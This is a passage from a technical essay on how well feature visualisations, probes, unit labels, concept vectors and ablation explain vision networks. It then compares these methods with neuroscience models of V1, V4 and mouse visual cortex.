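Later work found that people can apparently do part of this task using only the examples that don't excite the unit, by ruling out the wrong photograph. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly exciting examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on an image transformer. Because the size of this effect depends on the model, it can change the ranking. In the 2023 experiment, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer, but measured against these baselines, the transformer's score was higher, at about 26 points above compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

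Comparisons between models from that experiment are therefore shaky. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images looks more reliable. Borowski and colleagues also ran versions without unexciting examples, which people could have used to rule out answers, and photographs still helped more. When people saw a single example, they answered correctly 73% of the time with photographs and about 65% with synthetic images.

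Colin and colleagues then designed tasks without this shortcut, using features that sparse autoencoders had found in six image transformers. Each participant saw a synthetic image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly excited it, and heatmaps of where in each photograph it was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and others described it in words. The analysis covered 377 people. On a scale where chance is 50, participants scored 86 in the clicking task for features from a transformer trained on labelled photographs. They scored between 71 and 80 for features from four general-purpose models of the same size, trained in newer ways. Scores in the description task were also lower for these four models.

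So newer models do seem harder to interpret, at least among these six. Colin and colleagues argue that models don't have to become less interpretable to become more capable, because interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance. With only six models, though, a correlation has to be very strong to reach significance. The estimated correlations for classifying and segmenting images were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, as they would be if there were a trade-off. The data leave open whether there is one, and I wouldn't be surprised either way.

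People's confidence was also unreliable. They were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the model that scored lowest in the clicking task.

### Do visualisations take the same route as photographs?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for problems inside the network instead of testing people. They reasoned that if a visualisation for "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should produce much the same activations across the layers as photographs of cats do.

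They used the last layer of an ordinary InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one ImageNet category, so what it should detect is known. They made ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen categories. At every layer, they compared the activations from two images using a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the activations have the same order from weakest to strongest for both images and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They then rescaled the results so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same category and 0 meant as similar as two photographs of different categories.

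The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a cat visualisation had about as much in common with photographs of cats as photographs of pizza did. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in the early layers because of odd colours and textures. They expected a match in the middle and later layers, which respond to parts of objects, but didn't find one in many of the middle layers.

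A reviewer asked whether the visualisations failed only because they were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs, one of which contained no ImageNet categories. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same category in these sets still resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled photographs. This rules out mild unfamiliarity as the explanation. The researchers acknowledge that visualisations might be stranger than either set, but that would hardly make them better guides to how the network processes photographs.

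Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, which comes from final-layer units in one network and one way of making the pictures. The comparison covers every position in the image as well as every channel, so a visualisation with cat eyes scattered across the image would score worse because of its layout, even if it excited the right channels. The comparison is also little help in judging units in earlier layers, such as the curve detectors, for which evidence from drawn curves and from the weights agrees with the visualisations. It does show that an image can drive a category's score very high without the network processing it as it would a real example of that category.

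Passing the check would not prove a visualisation right either. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass, but viewers would probably conclude, wrongly, that the unit detects cows.

### When could a visualisation be guaranteed to be reliable?

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about how well someone can predict a unit's response to any other image if they know which images excite it most and least, and the activation for each.

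An example with a single pixel shows the difficulty. Suppose two units' outputs both rise with the pixel's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, but at mid-grey unit A outputs 0.01 and unit B outputs 0.99. Their visualisations are identical, because white excites each unit most and black excites it least. Anyone predicting the response to mid-grey from these images could guess 0.5 and be off by 0.49 for both units, and any other guess would be further off for one of them.

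The theorem extends this to neural networks in general. For any unit, and any rule a person uses to predict a unit's responses from its visualisations, there is another possible unit with exactly the same visualisations for which the rule's worst error is at least half of the unit's range. Always guessing the midpoint of the range would do no worse. No rule can guarantee a correct prediction of whether a given image will bring the unit closer to its maximum or its minimum.

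We can guarantee a prediction only with outside knowledge about the unit. If we know that the response to the single pixel is a straight line, the two extremes determine the line, and the response to mid-grey is exactly 0.5. With more than one pixel, even knowing that the response is linear isn't always enough. A known, low limit on how quickly the activation can change helps with the question of maximum or minimum, but no useful image classifier is nearly simple enough for exact prediction.

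This result concerns the worst case and does not establish how often visualisations mislead in practice. Trained networks may mostly be well behaved, and people in the experiments did beat chance. Geirhos and colleagues answer that an observer cannot know in advance which units are well behaved, and they leave the typical case as an open problem. The theorem also applies to photographs, since knowing the few that excite a unit most does not determine its response to the rest. The reason to prefer photographs therefore comes from the experiments with people rather than from the theorem.

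Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour, so a regulator should not rely on visualisations to audit a model that somebody else trained.

### What the pictures are still good for

Geirhos and colleagues still call the method a useful tool, but they recommend it for exploring a network, not for confirming a hypothesis about it. They advise researchers to always combine it with other evidence, including photographs from the dataset. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had written in 2017 that visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

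It is less clear that adding photographs to synthetic images helps people much. One group in the test with squares saw five photographs and four synthetic images for each unit, and did about as well as the groups that saw only one kind. The weights are probably more useful to add. The theorem applies to someone who knows only a unit's extremes, and the weights determine how the unit responds to everything else.

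I think these results refute the strong claim about causes, but visualisations are still useful for generating hypotheses. If a picture suggests that a pedestrian detector responds to crosswalk stripes, an engineer has good reason to test the detector on photographs of pedestrians away from crosswalks, though the evidence would come from the test rather than the picture.

### Making the images look natural

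Newer methods try to improve the pictures, mostly by using diffusion models, which turn noise into a realistic image in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce images that excite a chosen unit. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) generates realistic preferred images for network units and regions of the human brain without optimising each image separately. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts the older approach to features inside image generators.

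Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts are too restrictive, because many features have no good description in words. Their own method steers the diffusion model directly. At each step, it nudges the emerging image in the direction that raises the feature's activation. The aim is to draw images with probability

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where p(x) is how likely the image is as an ordinary photograph, s(x) is the activation and β sets the strength of the steering. With β = 1, if two images are equally natural and one has an activation higher by 2, the method should produce that one about 7.4 times as often. Activation maximisation looks for a single peak, whereas this method samples from a whole range of plausible images.

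Zhou and colleagues tested the new method on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared meaning, without knowing which method had produced it. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for an improved form of activation maximisation and 1.95 for a method based on prompts.

That is a clear improvement in how the pictures look to people. But the raters did not have to predict anything, and the DINOv2 results show that features can seem clearer than they are. The blinded comparison also left out ordinary photographs, which synthetic images failed to beat in the earlier experiments.

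Making the images look natural also has a drawback. A generator that has learned what photographs look like will put grass under a cow whether or not the grass excites the unit. As the pictures become more natural, more of their content may come from the generator, so it is less safe to assume that each thing in them raised the activation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: their method may miss patterns that matter to the model but never occur in natural images, which can include speckle that means nothing to a person.

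## What do probes and unit labels reveal?

In probing, a researcher picks a property, such as whether a photograph shows a night scene, and checks whether a classifier can predict it from a layer's activations. The images are labelled for that property, so the result is an accuracy figure. Feature visualisation starts with a unit instead, and the researcher tries to name what it detects by interpreting a picture.

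### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as its input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers, because they take a reading without affecting the network. Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the network's own weights alone. For a layer with activations h, the probe computes

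$$p = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

W has a row of weights for each category, and b has a constant for each. The softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a layer has two units, which output (3, 1) for a daytime photograph and (1, 3) for a nighttime one. A probe could have weights of (1, −1) for "day" and (−1, 1) for "night", with both constants at zero. The daytime photograph then scores 3 − 1 = 2 for day and −2 for night, which gives day a probability of about 98%. The scores are reversed for the nighttime photograph, so night gets the same probability.

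Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict ImageNet categories at the input of ResNet-50 and after each of its 16 blocks. The error rate fell almost steadily, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. Part of that fall probably comes from averaging each channel over the whole image, which they did to save memory. This would leave the first probe with only three numbers (average red, green and blue) and the last with 2,048.

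Later layers rearrange the information about the photograph so that a weighted sum can extract the category. They don't add information, since each layer receives only the previous layers' outputs. This rearrangement can happen without training. In a small digit-reading network with random weights, the probes' error rate fell from 8% to 2% through the layers.

### Information that a network doesn't use

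In the day and night example, suppose the next layer adds the two units. It gets 3 + 1 = 4 for the daytime photograph and 1 + 3 = 4 for the night one. Every later value is therefore the same for both photographs, so the difference between day and night cannot affect the output, even though the probe detects it perfectly.

Something similar happens in real models. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. In these experiments, a probe's accuracy did not track how much a property mattered to the model's behaviour. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) showed image transformers striped patterns at different angles. In most models, the deeper layers had fewer features selective for one angle, but a linear probe could still read the angle there.

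A probe may also have learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed this problem for probes trained to identify each word's part of speech from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so the probe had to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

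A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

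Critics of the measure point out that a probe must recognise a word before it can memorise a random tag for it, and that the model's activations help with that. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a type of probe that looked the least selective by this measure and the most selective by another. More importantly, a control task cannot show that the network uses the property. The probe for day and night could easily pass one even if the network ignored the difference.

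### Labelling units automatically

Probes read a whole layer, whereas Network Dissection assigns labels to single units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. The method has four steps:

1. Run every image through the network, record the unit's activation at each position, and enlarge this activation map to the size of the image.
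2. Mark the positions where the activation is in the top 0.5% of the unit's activations across all images.
3. Compare the marked area M with the area L that shows each concept.
4. Give the unit the label of the best-matching concept, if the match is good enough.

The measure of the match is intersection over union, with areas summed over the images:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

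If a unit's marked area is 100 pixels, dogs cover 400 pixels and 60 pixels are in both, the score is 60 / (100 + 400 − 60), or about 14%. The researchers counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 4%. This threshold is lenient, since two equally large areas pass if 8% of each overlaps the other. But a low score doesn't always mean a poor detector. If the marked area is 0.5% of all pixels and a concept fills 10% of them, the score can't exceed 5%, even when the marked area lies entirely within the concept.

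In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify scenes. One unit had an IoU of only 9.0% with airplanes, but when used alone as a classifier, it separated airplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The training labels included "airfield" and "runway" but not "airplane".

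How many units get a sensible label depends on the layer. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, had people judge the units of an AlexNet trained on scenes:

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units that people could describe | Automatic labels that people accepted, among those units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 59% | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 49% | 56% |
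| 3 | 384 | 64% | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 67% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 76% | 71% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all units with an acceptable automatic label, roughly 22% in the first layer and 54% in the fifth. Colours dominated the first layer and objects the fifth. The share of units that pass the 4% cut-off can be much lower. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction passed even in a ResNet, which the cut-off's developers had ranked as the most interpretable network.

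Training also affected what units detected. Networks trained to classify scenes had detectors for more concepts than those trained to classify objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One of these, trained to add colour to grey images, had almost no colour detectors. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made units much less interpretable while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

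Labels can also go out of date. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an object classifier on scenes, only 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer still detected the same concept. One that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. A manufacturer that relied on unit labels would have to check them again after every update.

Single units match human concepts far better than arbitrary combinations of units do. Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the 256 units in a layer of AlexNet with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that later layers can undo exactly. The network's abilities were unchanged, but the method found 80% fewer distinct concepts. Other combinations may match concepts even better than single units do, and sparse autoencoders are one way to look for them.

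A label may also be wrong in a way that matters. The software labelled one unit "crosswalk", while people had described it as "horizontal lines". An engineer working on a driving system would have to test the unit on other horizontal lines to find out which description was right. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) describes a newer approach that doesn't use a fixed list of concepts. A model that handles both images and text is given the 20 images that activate a unit most strongly, and it classifies the unit as responding to one feature or several. This still leaves out the weaker responses, which people found hardest to predict from visualisations.

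### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined a probe with a test of whether the property affects the output. To study stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector **v** is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. The sensitivity of category k to the concept, for an image x, is

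$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here f(x) is the layer's activations and h_k is the network's score for the category. The gradient ∇h_k lists how much the score changes with a small increase in each unit's activation, so S measures how much the score changes with a small step in the concept's direction.

In the earlier example, the "day" direction is about (0.71, −0.71). A network that adds the two units has a gradient of (1, 1), so its sensitivity is 0.71 − 0.71 = 0. This result is correct, because the difference does not affect the network's output. If the network gave the first unit twice the weight, the gradient would be (2, 1) and the sensitivity would be about 0.71.

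The TCAV score is the fraction of a category's images for which S is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that a small step towards "striped" raises the network's zebra score for 90% of zebra photographs. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and keep only concepts whose scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test eliminated "dotted" for zebras despite its high score.

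To check the TCAV scores, Kim and colleagues also trained four networks on pictures with printed captions, some of them wrong, and then removed the captions to estimate how much each network had relied on them. The scores closely matched these estimates. On a model that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave high scores to the right signs for the most severe grade. For the mild grade, it also gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease, and the model did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones.

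The score counts only the sign of S, however, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can score 1.0. The vector may also represent something other than the concept it is named for. Among pictures of stripes, those closest to a "CEO" vector were pinstripes, presumably because the photographs of CEOs contained suits. And a small step in activation space may not correspond to any change a camera could record.

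### What happens when researchers remove units

The most direct test of whether a network uses a unit is to set the unit's output to zero and measure the damage, which researchers call ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to ask whether the units most selective for one category matter most. They measured selectivity as

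$$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite category and μ_−max is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8.

Morcos and colleagues found that highly selective units were no more important than the rest. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, selectivity and importance had a correlation of −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do *less* damage. The early layers accounted for most of this, and the later ones showed no relationship. In a digit-reading network, the correlation was 0.095. They warned that studying selective units could mislead researchers, but they measured selectivity only for whole categories. A curve detector would score low on this measure because curves occur in every category,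 so the result is not evidence against curve detectors.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They took an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. For more than half the units in the same layer, removing just that unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points.

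A network that completely lost the ability to recognise one of 365 equally common categories would lose at most 0.27 percentage points of overall accuracy. This matters for safety because overall accuracy would barely fall even if the lost category were pedestrians.

Selectivity predicts this kind of damage better, but still not well. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the worst damage to any category. Some highly selective units were critical to a category, but many were unimportant.

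Removing groups of units gives clearer results. In the VGG-16 scene classifier, Bau, Zhu and colleagues ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much each one's removal hurt the recognition of ski resorts. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then tested the network on telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would score 50%:

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
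|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 units barely affected accuracy over all 365 categories, which fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern held on average for the other categories. This is strong evidence that the network relies on a few units for each category. It is weaker evidence for the unit labels, because the researchers chose the 20 units by how much accuracy dropped without them, not by what they detect.

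Ablation can also miss a unit's contribution when other units carry the same information, because removing any one of them does little harm. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises selectivity. In one network, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Increasing it lowered accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked whether the selectivity had moved to mixtures of units, and it apparently had not.

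These findings are compatible with the ski resort result. A network can learn to classify images without selective units, but one that has learned to use them may still fail when they are removed. Experiments on other networks therefore can't settle what a particular car's network relies on. Selectivity may also affect robustness. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Leavitt and Morcos later found that more selective networks resisted adversarial examples better, while less selective ones coped better with naturalistic disturbances.

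### The same problem in neuroscience

Neuroscientists use "decoding" to mean reading a property from recorded brain activity, and it supports the same limited conclusion as a probe. Hu and colleagues describe a human vision study in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. They also cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where researchers could still decode details of a task after excluding the individually selective neurons.

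Causal tests are much harder in a brain. Barrett and colleagues note that researchers can silence any unit in an artificial network and record every other unit, whereas silencing a single biological neuron is technically difficult. Neuroscientists more often stimulate or silence groups of cells. These experiments have shown that face-selective regions affect face perception, but not what those regions compute.

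Hu and colleagues propose a standard of proof for both fields. Researchers should treat their choice of what to study (a unit, a direction or a circuit) as a hypothesis. After decoding a property, they should remove or change that information and check that later stages and behaviour change as expected. They should then state what operation the component performs and predict where an intervention will and won't have an effect. Next, they should determine how the components depend on each other, and finally, which parts of the explanation still hold under different conditions or in a newly trained network.

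An experiment on mice shows why the dependencies matter. Neurons on both sides of a motor area become active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to its normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the movement. Evidently, either side could maintain the plan and restore the other, so an experimenter who silenced only one might have concluded that the area hardly mattered. Researchers who remove one unit at a time from a network risk making the same mistake.

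The proposal is demanding, and Hu and colleagues don't specify how large an effect must be or how many rival explanations a researcher must rule out. Under the proposal, a probe's accuracy or a unit's label is only a starting point. The ski resort experiment goes further by showing that the network depends on certain units, but it doesn't establish how later layers combine signals for snow, mountains, houses and trees into a decision.

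## How much of biological vision is understood?

Neuroscientists often measure how well they understand a visual area by how well their models predict its neurons' responses to new images. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) called predicting responses to arbitrary stimuli the "ultimate test" of such knowledge. Models of the visual cortex were far from passing it at the time.

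### The standard model of a V1 neuron

Most research on V1 starts from a standard model with three parts: a linear filter, a nonlinearity and normalisation. The filter works like the 3×3 edge filter in the worked example of convolution, except that it also covers the recent past. If I(x, y, t) is the brightness at position (x, y) a time t ago, and K_i holds the weights of neuron i, the neuron's linear response is

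$$L_i = \sum_{x,y,t} K_i(x,y,t)\; I(x,y,t)$$

A neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes per second, so the model replaces negative values of L with zero, as a ReLU does, and raises the result to a power n. Normalisation then divides this by the activity of the neuron and its neighbours. With a common formula that *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* sets out, the firing rate is

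$$r_i = \gamma\,\frac{L_i^{\,n}}{\rho^{\,n} + \sum_k L_k^{\,n}}$$

Here γ is the highest possible rate, and ρ sets how strong the input must be to produce a substantial response.

If γ is 100 spikes per second, ρ is 10 and n is 2, a neuron with a filter output L of 10 fires at 100 × 100 / (100 + 100) = 50 spikes per second when no other neuron is active. Doubling the contrast of the image doubles L to 20, but the rate rises only to 80. Doubling it again gives 94, so the response levels off. If L returns to 10 and a second pattern gives a neighbouring neuron a filter output of 20, the first neuron's rate falls to 100 × 100 / (100 + 100 + 400), or about 17, although its own filter output is still 10. Real V1 neurons show a similar effect. Stripes at the preferred angle excite a neuron less when stripes at right angles appear at the same time.

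A model of a complex cell needs at least two filters, because the cell responds to a stripe pattern wherever it falls in the receptive field. The usual model has two striped filters, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and adds the squares of their outputs. If the pattern's position corresponds to an angle φ within the cycle, the outputs are A cos φ and A sin φ. Their squares add up to A², so the response doesn't depend on the position.

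These models predict quite well which angles and directions of movement a V1 neuron prefers, but its firing during natural vision is harder to predict. Carandini and colleagues describe experiments by Stephen David and Jack Gallant, who showed monkeys movies that simulated what a neuron receives as the eyes move around a photograph. A conventional model predicted about 40% of the explainable variance in V1 responses. A similar model predicted only about 10% in V4, though it left out how V4 responses change over time.

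### Where the 85% figure came from

The best-known estimate comes from Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who concluded in 2005 that as much as 85% of V1's function was still unexplained. In slides on the same argument, *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen multiplied the fraction of V1 neurons that researchers had adequately sampled, about 0.4, by the fraction of variance in those neurons' responses that models explained, 0.3 to 0.4. The product is 0.12 to 0.16, which leaves 84% to 88% unexplained.

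The first fraction came from three biases in how researchers find neurons. An experimenter who lowers an electrode into the cortex tends to miss the following:

- neurons whose electrical spikes are small (5–10% of the population)
- neurons that don't seem to respond to visual stimuli (5–10%)
- neurons that rarely fire (50–60%)

If the groups didn't overlap, they would add up to 60–80% of neurons, so Olshausen called 40% a generous estimate of the share researchers had sampled. The figure for rarely firing neurons depends on indirect evidence. Studies of the brain's energy use imply that neurons in the primate cortex average less than one spike per second, while many published recordings show much higher rates even without a stimulus.

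For the second fraction, Olshausen cited tests of existing models on natural scenes. He also described an experiment in which he and colleagues showed movies to anaesthetised cats and fitted a model with a linear filter and a nonlinearity to each V1 neuron's responses. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was mostly well below 0.5. The model left out normalisation, so this wasn't a test of the full standard model.

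Olshausen had other reasons to think the standard picture was incomplete. Researchers had mostly tested cells with bars, spots and stripes, but a nonlinear system's response to simple patterns doesn't necessarily reveal how it responds to combinations of them. They couldn't test every pattern either, because a patch of only 8×8 pixels with 64 grey levels has more than 10^100 possible versions. He also suspected that the division into simple and complex cells might partly reflect the stimuli researchers had used.

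The 85% is best read as a rough argument that much was still unexplained. Multiplying the fractions counts every unsampled neuron as completely unexplained. If those neurons behaved like the sampled ones, the explained share would be 30–40%, not 12–16%. The calculation also equates variance in firing with function, but a model could miss a small part of the variance that matters a great deal to the animal.

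### Predicting V1 with convolutional networks

Later researchers obtained better predictions by replacing hand-designed filters with convolutional networks. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) recorded from two awake macaques as they fixated on a small target. They showed the macaques 1,450 photographs, along with textures synthesised from them, for 60 milliseconds each.

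The researchers scored each model by the share of explainable variance it predicted. With E for the model's average squared error, N for the variance from trial-to-trial noise and V for the total variance, this is

$$1 - \frac{E - N}{V - N}$$

Suppose the total variance is 10, the noise is 4 and the model's error is 7. Subtracting the noise from both the total variance and the error leaves 6 and 3, so the score is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Measured against the total variance, the same predictions would score 30%. A score of 100% means all the remaining error comes from noise.

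One approach took VGG-19, a network that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and predicted each neuron's response from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. Another trained a smaller convolutional network directly on the neurons' responses. The average scores were:

| Model | Explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| One linear filter and a nonlinearity | 16.3% |
| A bank of edge and stripe filters, with the sums of squares used for complex cells | 45.6% |
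| Convolutional network trained on the neurons | 49.8% |
| Fifth convolutional layer of VGG-19 | 51.6% |

The networks performed best, but by a modest margin. Most of the improvement over a single filter came from using a bank of filters, an approach that follows directly from older ideas about simple and complex cells. The best model still did not account for nearly half the explainable variance.

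Cadena and colleagues conclude that V1 performs more steps of nonlinear processing than earlier theories allowed, because VGG-19's fifth layer predicted the neurons' responses much better than its first, which scored 31%. But the number of layers in a network is an unreliable guide to the number of steps in the brain. Early units in VGG-19 respond only to small patches of the image, and the best layer changed when the researchers changed the image resolution, although the fifth layer at the original resolution remained the best overall. Their other network needed only three convolutional layers. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes two-layer models of V1 in mice and monkeys.

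It was also unclear what the networks had captured that the filter bank had missed. Their advantage was not specific to simple cells or complex cells, or to neurons with especially narrow tuning. Cadena and colleagues suggested normalisation as one possible explanation. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* then introduced a model with one layer of filters followed by normalisation, which learned which filters should suppress which. It beat the older models and came much closer than they had to matching the deep networks. This is encouraging because people can read the rule for suppression directly from the small model's weights.

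### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

A digital twin is a network fitted to neural recordings so that researchers can experiment on it instead of the neurons. The main worry is that a twin trained on natural scenes will fail on other kinds of stimuli. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) tested this in mice.

The researchers first trained a network on the responses of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, using more than 900 minutes of recordings made while the mice watched natural videos. One part of the network corrects for where the mouse is looking, and another takes in its running speed and pupil size, which affect activity in the visual cortex. The largest part, the core, turns the video into features that all the neurons share. A final part predicts each neuron's response from a weighted sum of these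 features at one location.

To model a new mouse, the researchers kept the core fixed and fitted the other parts to the new animal's responses to natural videos. They then tested the model on stimuli they hadn't used to train any part of it: moving dots, flashing dots, drifting striped patches and a kind of moving noise. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the responses.

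For the striped patches, the median neuron's score in the models with the shared core exceeded 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed over an hour of video to do as well. On new natural videos, the models with the shared core passed 0.65 for every mouse with less than 30 minutes of data.

This is much stronger evidence than accuracy on additional natural videos would be, because a model that had only learned regularities of natural scenes should have failed on dots and noise. But researchers chose the new stimuli and showed them all on a monitor. Good predictions for drifting stripes don't guarantee good predictions for, say, a real predator that the mouse can run away from.

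### Why the scores don't form a trend

The figures of 40% in 2005, 51.6% in 2019 and 0.65 in 2025 don't form a single trend, because the first two are shares of variance and the third is a correlation. For a model whose predictions have the right scale, the share of explainable variance it captures is roughly the square of its normalised correlation, so 0.65 corresponds to about 42%. On that conversion, the mouse model would score lower than Cadena and colleagues' model of macaque V1. This doesn't make it worse, since it predicted responses to continuous video in several visual areas of a different species.

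Carandini and colleagues had already warned in 2005 that differences in stimuli, timescales and measures of quality prevented meaningful comparisons. For instance, a neuron's average rate over 60 milliseconds is easier to predict than the timing of its individual spikes. The only safe comparisons are between models tested on the same neurons and images, such as those in the table.

The choice of neurons also matters, and Olshausen's complaint about sampling still applies. Cadena and colleagues isolated 262 neurons and kept the 166 for which at least 15% of the variance came from the stimulus. The data for the two-layer mouse models came from 29,608 neurons, of which 14,504 responded reliably enough to include. Excluding the rest is reasonable, because nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on a neuron whose response is almost all noise. But a neuron that responds unreliably to flashed photographs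 may respond reliably to something else, such as an object the animal is trying to catch. Modern microscopes detect many more neurons than a single electrode did, but the published scores still cover only those that respond reliably to the stimuli used in the experiment.

### Images made for one neuron

Because a digital twin is an ordinary network, researchers can use activation maximisation on it and then show the resulting image to the animal. Two groups did this in 2019. Edgar Walker and colleagues made images that excited neurons in mouse V1 more than control images did. Many of these images contained more complicated patterns than the edges and stripes expected from the standard model. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to make images that pushed many recording sites in macaque V4 beyond the activity that natural images had produced.

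These experiments show some control over the neurons, but they reveal only one extreme of each neuron's range. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied both extremes in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*. They recorded from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while macaques viewed thousands of photographs, and built a digital twin of each neuron. They then synthesised the images that should excite and suppress each neuron most, and ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins to find ones that should have the same effects.

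Karantzas and colleagues found that many neurons in V1 and V4 fire at a substantial rate even when the screen is a uniform grey, whereas in the classical picture a neuron is nearly silent until its preferred feature appears. For each of these neurons, one feature raises the rate and a different, equally specific feature lowers it. Photographs that resemble neither feature produce rates in between, and the rate changes roughly linearly as photographs become less like one feature and more like the other. They found the same arrangement in mice.

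In these neurons, one feature raises the firing rate and the other lowers it, so the two can be distinguished by the rate, unlike in polysemantic units, where the output alone doesn't show which of several things is present. A unit with a ReLU could distinguish two features this way only if its output for a neutral image were well above zero.

The finding means the standard model's account of inhibition is probably too simple. Normalisation treats inhibition mainly as general damping by nearby activity, whereas these neurons seem to be inhibited by specific features. Karantzas and colleagues note that studies of wiring in mice and flies have also found inhibitory neurons that target particular groups of cells.

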